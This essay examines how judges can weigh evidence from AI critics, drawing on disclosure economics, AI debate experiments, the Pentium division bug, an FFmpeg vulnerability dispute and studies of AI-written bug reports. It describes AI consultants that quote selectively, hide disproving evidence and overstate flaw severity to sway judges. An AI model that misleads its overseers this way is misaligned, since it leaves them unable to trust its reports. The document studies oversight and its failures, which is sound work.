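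The proof uses the fact that the salesman can always reveal everything. Whatever he reports must therefore leave the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as the full truth would. A rational buyer's opinions are right on average, so they can be too high in some cases only if they are too low in others. Since they are never too low, they must always be exactly right. The buyer reaches the correct opinion by assuming the worst about anything the salesman withholds.

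An AI critic that gains when work is rejected is in a similar position, except that it is arguing against the work. If the judge knows that the critic ran 10,000 invoices and could have reported every failure, the judge can infer from three reported failures that the other 9,997 passed. Whenever the critic is silent about something it must have checked, the judge should doubt the critic's case and think better of the work.

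This depends on the critic having room to report everything. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces of data. He assumes that the pieces are independent given the product's quality, and that better products tend to produce better data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a critic has room for only three failures, the judge learns only that at least three of the 10,000 invoices failed, and the real number could be three or three thousand.

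The inference weakens further if the judge doesn't know how much evidence the critic has. Milgrom mentions this case as promising but doesn't explore it. For example, a critic that tries 10 inputs on a program with a 30% failure rate has a 62% chance of finding at least three failures, and a critic that tries 10,000 inputs on a program with a 0.03% failure rate has a 58% chance. The first program fails a thousand times as often, but a judge who sees three failures and doesn't know how many inputs the critic tried can hardly tell the two programs apart.

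Not knowing whether the critic looked at all has a similar effect. Suppose that half of the programs that fail on some strange input also fail on ordinary ones. The critic tests ordinary inputs with probability p, and if they fail it reports this. When it reports nothing about ordinary inputs, the chance that they work is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2-p}$$

If the critic always tests something, its silence proves that the thing works. If the critic tests it only with probability p, silence leaves a 67% chance that it works when p = 0.5 and a 53% chance when p = 0.1, barely higher than before the critic started. A judge who runs the critic on their own machines can partly fix this by logging every test the critic runs, which brings the situation closer to the one Milgrom assumed.

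### When the judge can check only part of the evidence

The judge often has time to check only some of the critic's claims. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a speaker who wants a listener to grant a request. Whether the listener should grant it depends on two facts that only the speaker knows. The listener knows how likely each combination of facts is and can check one of the two without error. The listener commits in advance to a rule for what to check and when to agree.

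Some mistakes are unavoidable here. Suppose an employer wants to hire only people who did well in both of their previous jobs, but has time to call just one former employer. A candidate who did well in only one job can tell the same story as one who did well in both, and will pass if the employer calls about that job. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, whatever rule the employer uses, the chances of a mistake about the three candidates (one who did well in both jobs, one only in the first, and one only in the second) add up to at least 1. They also show that with two facts the best rule makes a mistake at most a third of the time overall.

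One of their examples applies well to a critic. The two facts could be how often a flaw occurs in use and how much harm it does each time. Both are scored from 0 to 1, and every combination is equally likely. The judge should reject the work if the scores add up to at least 1.

- If the judge ignores the critic and always checks frequency, the best rule is to reject when it is at least 1/2. This gives the wrong decision 25% of the time.
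- If the critic chooses which score to show and the judge keeps the bar at 1/2, the judge is still wrong 25% of the time, and every mistake is a rejection of acceptable work.
- If the critic chooses and the judge raises the bar to 2/3, the judge is wrong only 16.7% of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better.

Letting the critic select its evidence can help, because the critic can identify the strong evidence. But it helps only if the judge holds selected evidence to a higher standard than evidence picked blindly.

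In other cases it is best to check at random. Glazer and Rubinstein give the example of a lawyer who claims that two witnesses contradict each other, before a judge who can investigate only one of them. Neither testimony is informative alone. The judge should first have the lawyer commit to an account of both testimonies, and should then toss a coin to decide which witness to question. Similarly, a judge of software can have the critic commit to a failure rate and then rerun a random sample. Suppose the critic claims that 30% of invoices fail, but the real figure is 0.03%. There is a 99.4% chance that 20 randomly chosen invoices will all pass, a result that would be almost impossible if the claim were true.

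All of this assumes the judge can check any fact they choose to. That is reasonable for a failure rate on a fixed set of invoices, but finding out how much harm a failure does may take more than rerunning a test.

### A real flaw becomes weaker evidence as critics improve

A critic's skill at finding flaws can also give a false picture. Almost any large piece of work contains small flaws, and a strong critic will find some of them whether or not the work is good.

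Suppose that good work contains on average 3 trivial flaws, each of them real and easy to confirm. Bad work contains those and on average 1 serious flaw. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent rare events, and the critic finds each flaw with probability q. The number of flaws it finds is then also Poisson, with mean 3q for good work and 4q for bad work. A Poisson count with mean m is zero with probability exp(−m), so the chance of finding at least one flaw is

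$$1 - e^{-3q} \ \text{ for good work} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - e^{-4q} \ \text{ for bad work}$$

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the critic finds a real flaw in bad work, divided by the chance that it finds one in good work. It measures how strongly finding a real flaw should move a judge towards thinking the work is bad. If the ratio is 1, the finding should not move the judge at all.

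| q | Good work: at least one flaw found | Bad work: at least one flaw found | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 33% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 86% | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 93% | 97% | 1.04 |

A judge who started at even odds would move to 56% confidence that the work is bad after hearing from the weak critic, and to 51% after hearing from the strong one. (With exactly one serious flaw in every piece of bad work, the ratios at the two ends would be 1.29 and 1.06, so little depends on that detail.)

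Counting the flaws helps less than one might hope. The likelihood ratio for finding exactly n flaws is

$$\left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^n e^{-q}$$

If the weak critic finds three confirmed flaws, the ratio is 2.1, which is decent evidence against the work. If the strong critic finds three, the ratio is 0.96, which very slightly favours the work, because we would expect a critic that good to find more flaws in bad work.

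Severity labels change the result. If the critic labels its findings correctly, one serious flaw proves that the work is bad, and the better critic is much more useful because the chance of finding such a flaw in bad work rises from 10% at q = 0.1 to 59% at q = 0.9. But the labels have to be accurate. If the strong critic presents one trivial flaw in ten as serious, the likelihood ratio for "the critic found a serious flaw" is 2.9. If it presents half of them as serious, the ratio falls to 1.2.

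The calculation also depends on trivial flaws being common. If good work contained only 0.1 trivial flaws on average, and bad work contained the same average plus one serious flaw, any confirmed flaw from the strong critic would give a ratio of about 7. A rate that low may be realistic for a ten-line function but is hard to believe for a large code base.

### Arguing from verified quotations

Experiments on debate have tested how genuine but selected evidence affects judges. In a debate, two speakers argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. In the experiments below, the speakers supported their arguments with quotations from a story, so the judge could trust that the quotations were accurate but not that they were fairly chosen.

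In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, writers argued for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, using up to 500 characters and one to three quotations. The 194 judges then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All could open the story, some also saw the quotations for both answers, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, judges chose correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments.

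The quotations therefore helped a little and the arguments did not. When judges saw arguments, each additional quotation made them 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, but judges still did no better than without any arguments. This suggests that the earlier result wasn't weak simply because the writers never answered each other.

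In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results with AI debaters. They used questions from the same collection of stories, but their judges couldn't see the story at all. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. For comparison, they tested "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, which is correct half of the time, and the judge can question the model.

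| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong verdicts that human judges gave in the main test. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted selectively, choosing passages that seemed to support their answer and avoiding the ones that disproved it. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but when none came they couldn't tell whether it didn't exist or the consultant was hiding it. Milgrom left aside this case, where the buyer doesn't know what information the salesman has.

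Model judges became less accurate when the consultant was made more persuasive, by generating many arguments and keeping the most convincing, but judges became more accurate when both debaters were made more persuasive. Khan and colleagues also tested quotations and arguments separately. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with both, and lowest with arguments alone. So the verified evidence was valuable even though both sides had selected it, and the arguments around it mostly helped the side that was wrong.

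These models are now old, and later work has complicated the case for debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that the advantage shrinks when judges can see the story themselves, which suggests that part of the gain came from fetching evidence, not from helping judges weigh it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with "double consultancy", where the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither speaker responds to the other. Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides, and rebuttal added little. On easy questions, judges were right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with a single consultant. On hard questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%.

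*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reached a similar conclusion in 2026 for programming problems and visual puzzles, using a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often without rejecting many more correct ones. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in those three pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

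Those tasks favour critics, however. A competition program has to pass every test and a puzzle answer has to match exactly, so one valid counterexample is enough to prove a solution wrong. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether critics mislead judges about rates.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, which are closer to ordinary disagreements. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no tool for verifying quotations. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but stayed about the same with a single consultant. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. After reading a debate, human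 judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

Judges may also rely on evidence that is true but doesn't show which of the two answers is right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) sorted judges' explanations by the kind of evidence they relied on. Judges who relied mainly on opportunity, meaning that someone could have done it, were right only 41% of the time, and those who relied on behaviour were right 29% of the time. Judges who cited physical evidence did better overall, but there were few of them, and in one story they did worse than the other judges.

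### Can an opponent supply the missing context?

Adding an opponent is the natural remedy when a critic selects which evidence to show. If the opponent has the same evidence and a reason to show it, the judge no longer needs to know how much the critic is holding back. The difference between the consultancy and debate results in Khan and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that this can work.

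The opponent still has to choose the right evidence. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater arguing for the correct answer had picked its quotations poorly, often missing a passage that would have proved its case or refuted the other side. Both debaters had the whole story, and a single sentence was often decisive. Today's models would presumably search a short story far better, but Khan and colleagues note that it is unclear how well the method carries over to questions that need much more evidence.

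The opponent can't rebut the invoice program's three failures with a single success, so it has to present the overall failure rate. The judge can check that rate by rerunning the program on a random sample of the invoices. An opponent with access to the critic's test log can therefore correct the impression of three failures out of three. It can't do the same if the dispute is about whether the 10,000 invoices resemble the ones that customers send. The records that would settle this may belong to a company that has shared them with neither side. If the critic and the opponent are copies of the same model, they may also overlook the same context, and the judge would then hear no disagreement about it.

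The opponent also selects evidence. It might show the judge all 9,997 successes but omit that the three failures were the only invoices in the sample over $1 million.

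## Why does confirming a flaw not settle how much it matters?

If a program misreads three invoices for over $1 million each, the errors could cost a company more than all its other invoice errors combined. If the three invoices were for printer paper, a clerk would correct the totals and forget about them. The failing tests look the same in both cases, because a test only compares the program's total with the expected one.

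Even when the evidence reproduces and the flaw is real, its severity depends on at least five things that aren't in the test:

- How often the flaw occurs in use, which an input chosen by the critic can't show.
- What happens then. The test stops at the wrong output, while the harm comes from whatever uses that output.
- Who is exposed, and whether they would notice or could protect themselves.
- Whether someone can repair the flaw without changing the rest of the work.
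- What the work is for. An error of one cent is harmless in a budget forecast and unacceptable in a bank's ledger.

Severity also depends on the decision the judge has to make. In Test C, the billing module charged a customer twice after a timeout. Suppose that attaching a key to each retry would fix this. If the judge is deciding whether to release the module tonight, the flaw is reason enough to say no. If the judge is deciding whether to keep the module or rewrite it, the flaw hardly matters, because the repair takes a few lines. If the judge is deciding whether the same AI system should write payment code without review, the answer depends largely on how often the system makes mistakes like this one. A critic that labels the flaw "critical" has answered one of these questions and may mislead a judge who is asking another.

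### The Pentium division bug

In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician studying prime numbers, noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes got divisions wrong. Anyone with a Pentium could confirm it. Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, an article from that December, suggested typing this into a spreadsheet:

$$(4195835 \div 3145727) \times 3145727$$

The answer should be 4,195,835, since the multiplication undoes the division. A faulty Pentium gave 4,195,579, which is 256 too low. MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited* describes the error as about 61 parts per million. The error couldn't be blamed on the test, and Intel admitted the bug, so the public argument that followed was almost entirely about severity.

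The Pentium's division errors came from a faulty lookup table. The chip worked out a quotient two binary digits at a time, and at each step it looked up the next part of the answer in a table of 2,048 entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from the chip's circuitry, explains that five entries contained 0 where they should have contained 2. If a division reached one of those entries, the result was wrong and later steps couldn't correct it. This happened only with certain numerators and a divisor with a particular binary pattern. Typical bad divisors were very slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or one of those multiplied by a power of two.

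Intel's own testers had found the bug months before Nicely did, and the company held that it "doesn't even qualify as an errata". When the story became public, Intel estimated that an average spreadsheet user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping computers with Pentiums and published an estimate of one error every 24 days.

### Rebuilding the two estimates

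Both figures come from the same formula. If a user does n divisions a day, and each has a probability p of going wrong, the average number of days between errors is

$$T = \frac{1}{np}$$

Intel assumed that every pattern of binary digits was equally likely in both the numerator and the divisor, which gives an error in about 1 division in 9 billion. It also assumed 1,000 divisions a day:

$$T = \frac{9{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} = 9{,}000{,}000 \text{ days}$$

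That is about 24,600 years. The published figure of 27,000 is roughly 10% higher than Intel's rounded inputs give, but the difference doesn't affect the dispute.

IBM Research (1994) set out its own reasoning in more detail. It assumed that 1 divisor in 1,000 was capable of causing an error, and that 1 numerator in 100,000 would then trigger it, so p was 1 in 100 million. For n, it took a 90 MHz Pentium to carry out 75 million instructions a second, one in 16,000 of them a division. That makes about 4,687 divisions a second. A user who calculated for 15 minutes a day, or 900 seconds, would do 4.2 million:

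$$T = \frac{100{,}000{,}000}{4{,}687 \times 900} \approx 24 \text{ days}$$

Mixing the two companies' assumptions shows where the disagreement lay:

| | 1,000 divisions a day (Intel) | 4.2 million divisions a day (IBM) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 error in 9 billion (Intel) | 24,600 years | 5.8 years |
| 1 error in 100 million (IBM) | 274 years | 24 days |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 380,000. The chance of an error per division accounts for a factor of 90, and the number of divisions accounts for a factor of about 4,200, so the larger disagreement was about how much arithmetic people do with spreadsheets. The factor of 90 also came from a disagreement about how people use spreadsheets. IBM accepted that random digits would produce an error once in 9 billion divisions, but it denied that spreadsheets contain random digits.

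### Which assumptions were right?

IBM had a good point about the digits. A computer can't store most decimal fractions exactly, so subtracting 1.1 from 4.1 gives one of the dangerous divisors, a number very slightly below 3. When IBM's researchers added and subtracted ten random prices under $10, about 1 result in 300 was dangerous, compared with about 1 in 2,000 for prices under $100.

In Stanford News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, says that Intel assumed random data, while he and IBM assumed random programs. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (1995) started with the number 1 and had a computer add, subtract, multiply and divide the results at random. It made a division error every few minutes. With random data, it would have taken about 75 minutes of nonstop division to produce one. Pratt also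 divided what he called "bruised integers", which were small whole numbers minus a millionth. One in 400 of these divisions had a relative error of at least one in a million.

IBM's count of divisions was much weaker. Gwennap notes that when a spreadsheet recalculates, it mostly repeats the same divisions, because only a few numbers have changed. If the old divisions came out right, repeating them is safe. So n should count only new divisions, and he doubts that a spreadsheet would contain 4.2 million different numbers in a day. If 1 division in 100 were new, IBM's 24 days would become about six and a half years. Gwennap also objects that IBM ignored how many spreadsheet entries are ordinary whole numbers, which can't cause the error directly. He considers 1 in 100 million an extreme upper bound on the error rate. That seems fair for an office spreadsheet, but Pratt's experiments show that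 some calculations could have a much higher error rate.

Most errors were also small. According to Gwennap, more than 80% occurred beyond the sixth significant digit. IBM constructed an example in which a contractor uses ordinary business figures to calculate yearly pay after tax. The Pentium gave $43,690.53, while the correct answer was about $43,690.67. Everyday numbers could therefore trigger the bug, but the error here was only about 14 cents, which an ordinary user might never need to know about.

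*A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) reports that a large set of routine tests run by the makers of Mathematica, a program for technical computing, never triggered the bug naturally, and that no user had reported meeting it in real work. The test results are decent evidence that errors were rare in that kind of work. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence, because the chip gave no sign when an answer was wrong. Edelman (1997) thought it might well be infeasible to evaluate the risk to Pentium users.

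Even without a reliable average, individual users could make sensible decisions. Gwennap's advice differs by user, although he calculates the error rates below from Intel's figure for random numbers:

- Office users could mostly ignore the bug. Intel told callers that opening the computer to replace the chip was more likely to break something than the bug was.
- Engineers might run 100 million divisions a day, which would produce an error about every three months in precise calculations. He recommended that they get a corrected chip.
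- A mathematician running 9 billion divisions a day would get about one wrong answer daily. He thought that mathematicians should switch machines, and treat their earlier results as suspect.

Intel had another decision to make, because it was responsible for every chip. Gwennap estimated that 4 to 5 million faulty Pentiums had shipped. If 4.5 million users each did 1,000 divisions a day, there would be about one wrong answer every two days on Intel's assumptions. On IBM's assumptions, there would be about 190,000 a day.

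At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who could convince it that they needed the accuracy. Gwennap expected that programme to cost less than $10 million. Customers were furious at having to justify themselves, and on 19 December Intel agreed to replace anyone's chip, at a cost of $475 million. Gwennap's technical assessment still looks sound, but it didn't show how much the bug would matter to Intel.

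### A decoder for a 1995 video game

Everyone in the Pentium dispute could treat errors as accidents. Security flaws are different, because someone may be trying to cause them.

FFmpeg is free software for reading and converting video, and Kempf (2026) writes in *FFmpeg 9.0* that most media players rely on it. In August 2025 its developers fixed a flaw in the decoder for an old LucasArts video format. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that searches for security holes, had found the flaw. Rudra (2025), in *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, quotes the project as saying that the fix affected the first 10 to 20 frames of Rebel Assault II, a game from 1995. The developers were complaining that AI was flooding them with reports that didn't deserve a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

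The flaw was not in doubt. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025) describes how a specially made file could make the decoder release a piece of memory and then write four bytes into it. By then, the program might be using that memory for something else.

The maintainers had a strong case. Hardly anyone watches video in this LucasArts format, and volunteers support it because they want FFmpeg to play every video file ever made. Their time was already short, and any time they spent on this decoder was time they couldn't spend on one that millions of people use. On 8 August, Niedermayer (2025), in *fuzzer and security issues*, counted 17 open security vulnerabilities and 57 open issues of all kinds from Google's automated testing service. He wrote that the steady stream of security issues was helping to delay FFmpeg's next release, and that reports written entirely by AI were now adding to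 it.

Google also set the schedule, under a policy of announcing within a week that it has reported a vulnerability and publishing the details after 90 days, whether or not a fix exists. The maintainers thought that Google, one of the richest companies in the world, should pay for the work or send a fix with the report. Jacobs, in *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*, describes their frustration at having to handle minor reports as urgently as critical ones. He notes that the maintainer of libxml2, another widely used library, had recently stepped down, citing the volume of minor security reports and the lack of pay.

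The maintainers' defenders added that any company accepting videos from strangers should already be protecting itself. It can build FFmpeg without support for rare formats and run it in a sandbox, which limits what a hijacked program can reach. For a company that does both, this flaw adds very little risk.

The opposing argument is that an attacker can choose the format. The attack works even if almost nobody owns Rebel Assault II, because the attacker can make a malicious file, name it `movie.mp4` and send it to someone. According to the CVE record, FFmpeg could trigger the flaw just by checking whether a file was in the LucasArts format. Rare legitimate use therefore doesn't limit exposure. It may even increase the risk, since fewer people will have run into the decoder's bugs by accident.

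The flaw's severity depends heavily on whether the decoder is normally present. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage, one programmer was sure that FFmpeg leaves out such old formats unless someone deliberately adds them. Others ran a command on Ubuntu and Debian, two common versions of Linux, and found this one included by default. Participants also recalled a tool that broke into iPhones through JBIG2, an image format that almost nobody used in Apple's messaging app. A company like Google can build its own restricted version of FFmpeg, but a person who opens a downloaded video may not know that FFmpeg is involved.

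There is less evidence that attackers do this to FFmpeg. When someone in the same discussion asked for one documented attack through its libraries in twenty years, people cited an Android flaw in different software and a demonstration by the messaging company Signal against a product containing a nine-year-old copy of FFmpeg. Attacks can go undetected, but the lack of a documented one counts against treating every such flaw as an emergency.

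The opposing case is stronger on exposure, because the format's obscurity doesn't protect anyone who has the decoder installed. The maintainers' best argument is about who should do the work, and it would be just as strong if the flaw were severe. The repair was small, with about 30 lines added or removed in one file, so it was easier to decide whether someone should fix the flaw than whether volunteers should delay a release for it.

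### One bad outcome is enough for a high rating

Google and the software company Red Hat both scored the FFmpeg flaw on CVSS, the industry's standard ten-point scale. Google gave it 8.7, which counts as high. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-59734* gives a draft score of 6.5. They used different versions of the scale, so the totals aren't strictly comparable, but the assumptions behind them are. Google assumed that an attacker could read and alter data but not crash the program. Red Hat assumed that an attacker could only crash the program. They worked from the same technical description but disagreed on all three kinds of impact.

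The description is consistent with both views. According to it, writing the four bytes could "potentially" corrupt the records a program keeps of its own memory. Attackers can sometimes use this kind of damage to take control of a program, but often the program just crashes.

If a rating describes the worst plausible outcome, then high and low ratings make different kinds of claim:

$$\text{severity} \geq s \iff \exists \text{ a plausible outcome } x \text{ with } \text{harm}(x) \geq s$$

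$$\text{severity} < s \iff \forall \text{ plausible outcomes } x,\ \text{harm}(x) < s$$

A rater can defend a high severity rating by describing one plausible way for things to go badly. A low rating is harder to defend because the rater has to claim that no plausible outcome is worse, including outcomes nobody has thought of. That is a universal claim, so a single counterexample would refute it.

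A judge who knows little about the work can follow a story in which four stray bytes lead to stolen data, but is poorly equipped to rule it out. That might take knowledge of how the program arranges its memory, what the operating system prevents, and which companies use a sandbox. Raters probably also have an incentive to err toward high ratings. If a flaw rated low leads to a break-in, everyone can see the mistake, but hardly anyone traces a late release back to 20 hours spent on overrated reports.

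Those definitions depend heavily on the word "plausible", and the judge can question what counts as plausible. A critic should have to say how likely the bad outcome is as well as describe it. Suppose one flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss, and another is certain to cause a $500 loss. The first has the worse possible outcome, but its expected loss is only $100. A company that could survive either loss should prioritize the second flaw. Ranking flaws by expected loss removes much of the advantage of high ratings, because the rater has to defend a probability whether the rating is high or low. However, the probability may be a guess, as it was for the Pentium, and an attacker can make a rare event happen regularly.

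### Flaws that look smaller than they are

This doesn't mean low ratings are usually right. Calling a flaw "only an edge case" is often a guess about why it exists, and the guess can be wrong.

Intel, for example, said a faulty script had left five entries out of the Pentium's table while copying it to the chip. This was reassuring because it meant the design was sound. Mike Schmit, who had written a book on programming the Pentium, told Dr. Dobb's that the bug "wasn't a conceptual design error" and didn't change his confidence in Intel's engineers. But *Intel's $475 million error* found that the table lacked 16 entries, 11 of which happened to have no effect, and attributes the gap to a mathematical mistake in how Intel had defined the table. The corrected table takes up 74 rows of circuitry, down from 112, so Intel evidently did more than add five missing entries.

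If that is right, Schmit's confidence rested on the wrong explanation. A copying error suggests that Intel should check its copying, while a mathematical error is a reason to recheck whatever else relied on the same reasoning. *The Pentium Problem* mentions a claim that someone at Intel had wrongly proved the chip would never use the missing entries. Pratt suspected something similar. He explains that testing might not have helped, because engineers who believe a calculation can never reach part of a table have no reason to test that part. He adds that checking a proof by hand can do harm by creating false confidence.

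The FFmpeg flaw was also part of a slightly bigger problem. Niedermayer (2025), in the patch *ff-tmp-sanm-unhack*, fixed crashes caused by three files from the same Big Sleep report. He removed what he called a "hack" in how the decoder adjusted a stored picture, then fixed a second fault that could let the decoder keep reading memory it had already released. He thought this probably came from the strange way the original game's decoder handled memory. A developer who had only blocked the first file might have left the other two still able to crash the decoder.

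Minor flaws can also combine. Suppose the billing module's queue sometimes stalls for a weekend, and the payment processor discards old retry keys. Each seems harmless, but together they cause a customer to be charged twice, because a retry on Monday carries a key that the processor discarded on Saturday. A judge who rates each problem separately will rate both low, and no test of either one alone will reveal the double charge.

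A low rating can go out of date too. In October 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known attacks using the FFmpeg flaw and judged that attackers couldn't automate one. Judgments like that depend on how much work an attack takes, and AI is reducing the work. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now build working attacks from public hints about a flaw, which leaves defenders less time to repair it. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, agrees that attackers can run the same models as defenders, and thinks attackers probably also share the defenders' main problem of working out which reported flaws are real.

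A judge can't treat every small flaw as a sign of something worse. By January 2014, an automated search by Google (2014) had led to 1,120 fixes in FFmpeg, and Google described only some of the bugs as security issues. If the project had stopped to redesign something after each one, it would have got nothing else done. The judge should ask why the flaw is there. If the cause is a typing mistake, the judge can fix it and move on, but if it is a false belief about how the system works, the judge should look for other places that depend on that belief. A failing test doesn't show which it is, and finding out usually takes someone who understands the work.

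### Is severity just a matter of taste?

If experts can disagree by a factor of 380,000, one might conclude that severity is only a matter of taste.

But much of the disagreement was about facts, such as whether spreadsheets mostly repeat old divisions. Gwennap's objection to IBM's figure would stand whatever anyone felt about Intel. Someone settled whether Ubuntu includes the LucasArts decoder by running a command. Google and Red Hat can't both be right about whether an attacker could alter data. When people correct a factual mistake like these, their ratings should change, and people with very different tastes should agree on whether to raise or lower them.

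The facts needed to judge a flaw's severity aren't always available. Nobody knows how many divisions the average Pentium owner did in 1994, or what fraction of them involved bruised integers. The correct rating is therefore uncertain, but it is no more a matter of taste than an uncertain medical prognosis is.

The objection is right about part of severity. Two people could agree on every fact about the FFmpeg flaw and still disagree about how many hours volunteers should spend removing a small risk to strangers. Many Pentium owners would never have seen a wrong answer but still wanted a processor that divides correctly. Intel's engineers could tell customers how rare the errors were likely to be, but they had no special authority on whether customers should be content with a faulty chip. In its first replacement policy, Intel treated that as a question for its engineers.

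## How often do AI critics overstate flaws that turn out to be real?

The arguments over the Pentium and FFmpeg were each about one flaw. Measuring how often AI critics overstate real flaws requires checking a whole batch of reports to see whether each flaw is real and whether it is as important as the critic suggested. The false-alarm rates for fuzzing cover only whether the flaws are real. Reviewers have judged both for three sets of AI-written bug reports. In the main results, they decided that 43%, 31% and 88% of the real flaws mattered less than the reports implied.

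### Real bugs that weren't worth reporting

In a property-based test, a developer states a rule that a program should always obey, and a tool generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. For example, compressing a file and then decompressing it should give back the original. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 do the developer's part. The agent read a module's code and documentation, looked for rules that the code was meant to follow, and wrote and ran tests for them. When a test failed, the agent considered whether the test itself was wrong, and it wrote a report only if convinced that the bug was genuine.

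The researchers ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. They chose 30 of the packages by hand and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent wrote 984 reports, which cost about $5.56 each.

Two of the researchers then reviewed a random sample of 50 reports. They judged that 28 (56%) described valid bugs, and that 16 of those (32% of the sample) were bugs they would reasonably report to the package's maintainers. The other 12, or 43% of the valid bugs, weren't worth reporting. With so few bugs, the true share could be between about 25% and 61%.

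The full set of 984 reports was probably somewhat worse than the sample. Claude Opus 4.1 had scored every report to filter out clear false alarms, and the 50 in the sample came from the top 80%.

The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed their answers. Maaz and colleagues report a kappa of 0.31, a measure of how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

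Here p_o is the share of cases on which the reviewers agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each reviewer had said yes to half of the reports, they would have agreed on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.31 would mean they agreed on about 65%. That level of agreement is low for people who can run the evidence themselves. Neither reviewer had a maintainer's knowledge of every package in the sample, and the final percentages depend on how they resolved their disagreements.

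The reviewers used what they had learned to write a new scoring rubric, and had Claude Opus 4.1 apply it to all the reports. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score, 18 (86%) were valid, and 17 of those 18 (81% of the 21) were also worth reporting. The model could therefore rank bugs by importance fairly well once someone had told it what to look for. However, this wasn't a blind test, because the reviewers had designed the rubric and were checking only its top-scored reports.

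If 32% of the top 80% of reports were worth sending, the shortlist also missed most of them, since it contained only 17 of about 250. It would still suit a maintainer with time for only 21 reports, but not someone who needed to find every important bug.

### Bugs that the authors intended

Maaz and colleagues reported five bugs they found particularly interesting to developers, and three led to merged fixes. One was in NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work, where a random number generator sometimes returned negative numbers when it never should. Another fix added a missing closing bracket to a colour code. Each counts as one valid bug, though they are unlikely to matter equally.

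The developers of dateutil, a library for handling dates, rejected one of the five. The agent had tested whether the library's `easter()` function always returns a Sunday, and found that in various years it didn't when set to the Julian calendar. The developers replied that this was intended, because two calendar systems were involved, but admitted that the function's behaviour was confusing. Orthodox Easter in 2024 fell on Sunday 5 May, which is 22 April in the Julian calendar. Software that treats 22 April 2024 as a modern calendar date will calculate that it is a Monday.

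A similar case involved `LookupDict`, part of a popular Python library called requests. Its name and code both suggest that it is a kind of dictionary, Python's standard structure for looking up values. The agent tested it and found that it didn't behave like one. Someone had raised the same complaint in 2022, and a maintainer had answered that `LookupDict` was never meant to behave like a dictionary.

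Both tests were reasonable, and in both cases the program did what the report described. Reviewers might disagree about whether the Easter report was a false alarm or identified a real but minor flaw in the documentation. The split between "not real" and "real but unimportant" therefore depends partly on how reviewers classify behaviour that is confusing but intended.

### Security flaws that lost their high ratings

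Much larger numbers come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic has used its Claude models to look for security flaws in widely used open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the Claude Mythos Preview model had reported 23,019 possible flaws by May and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 by trying to reproduce each one and then rating its severity again.

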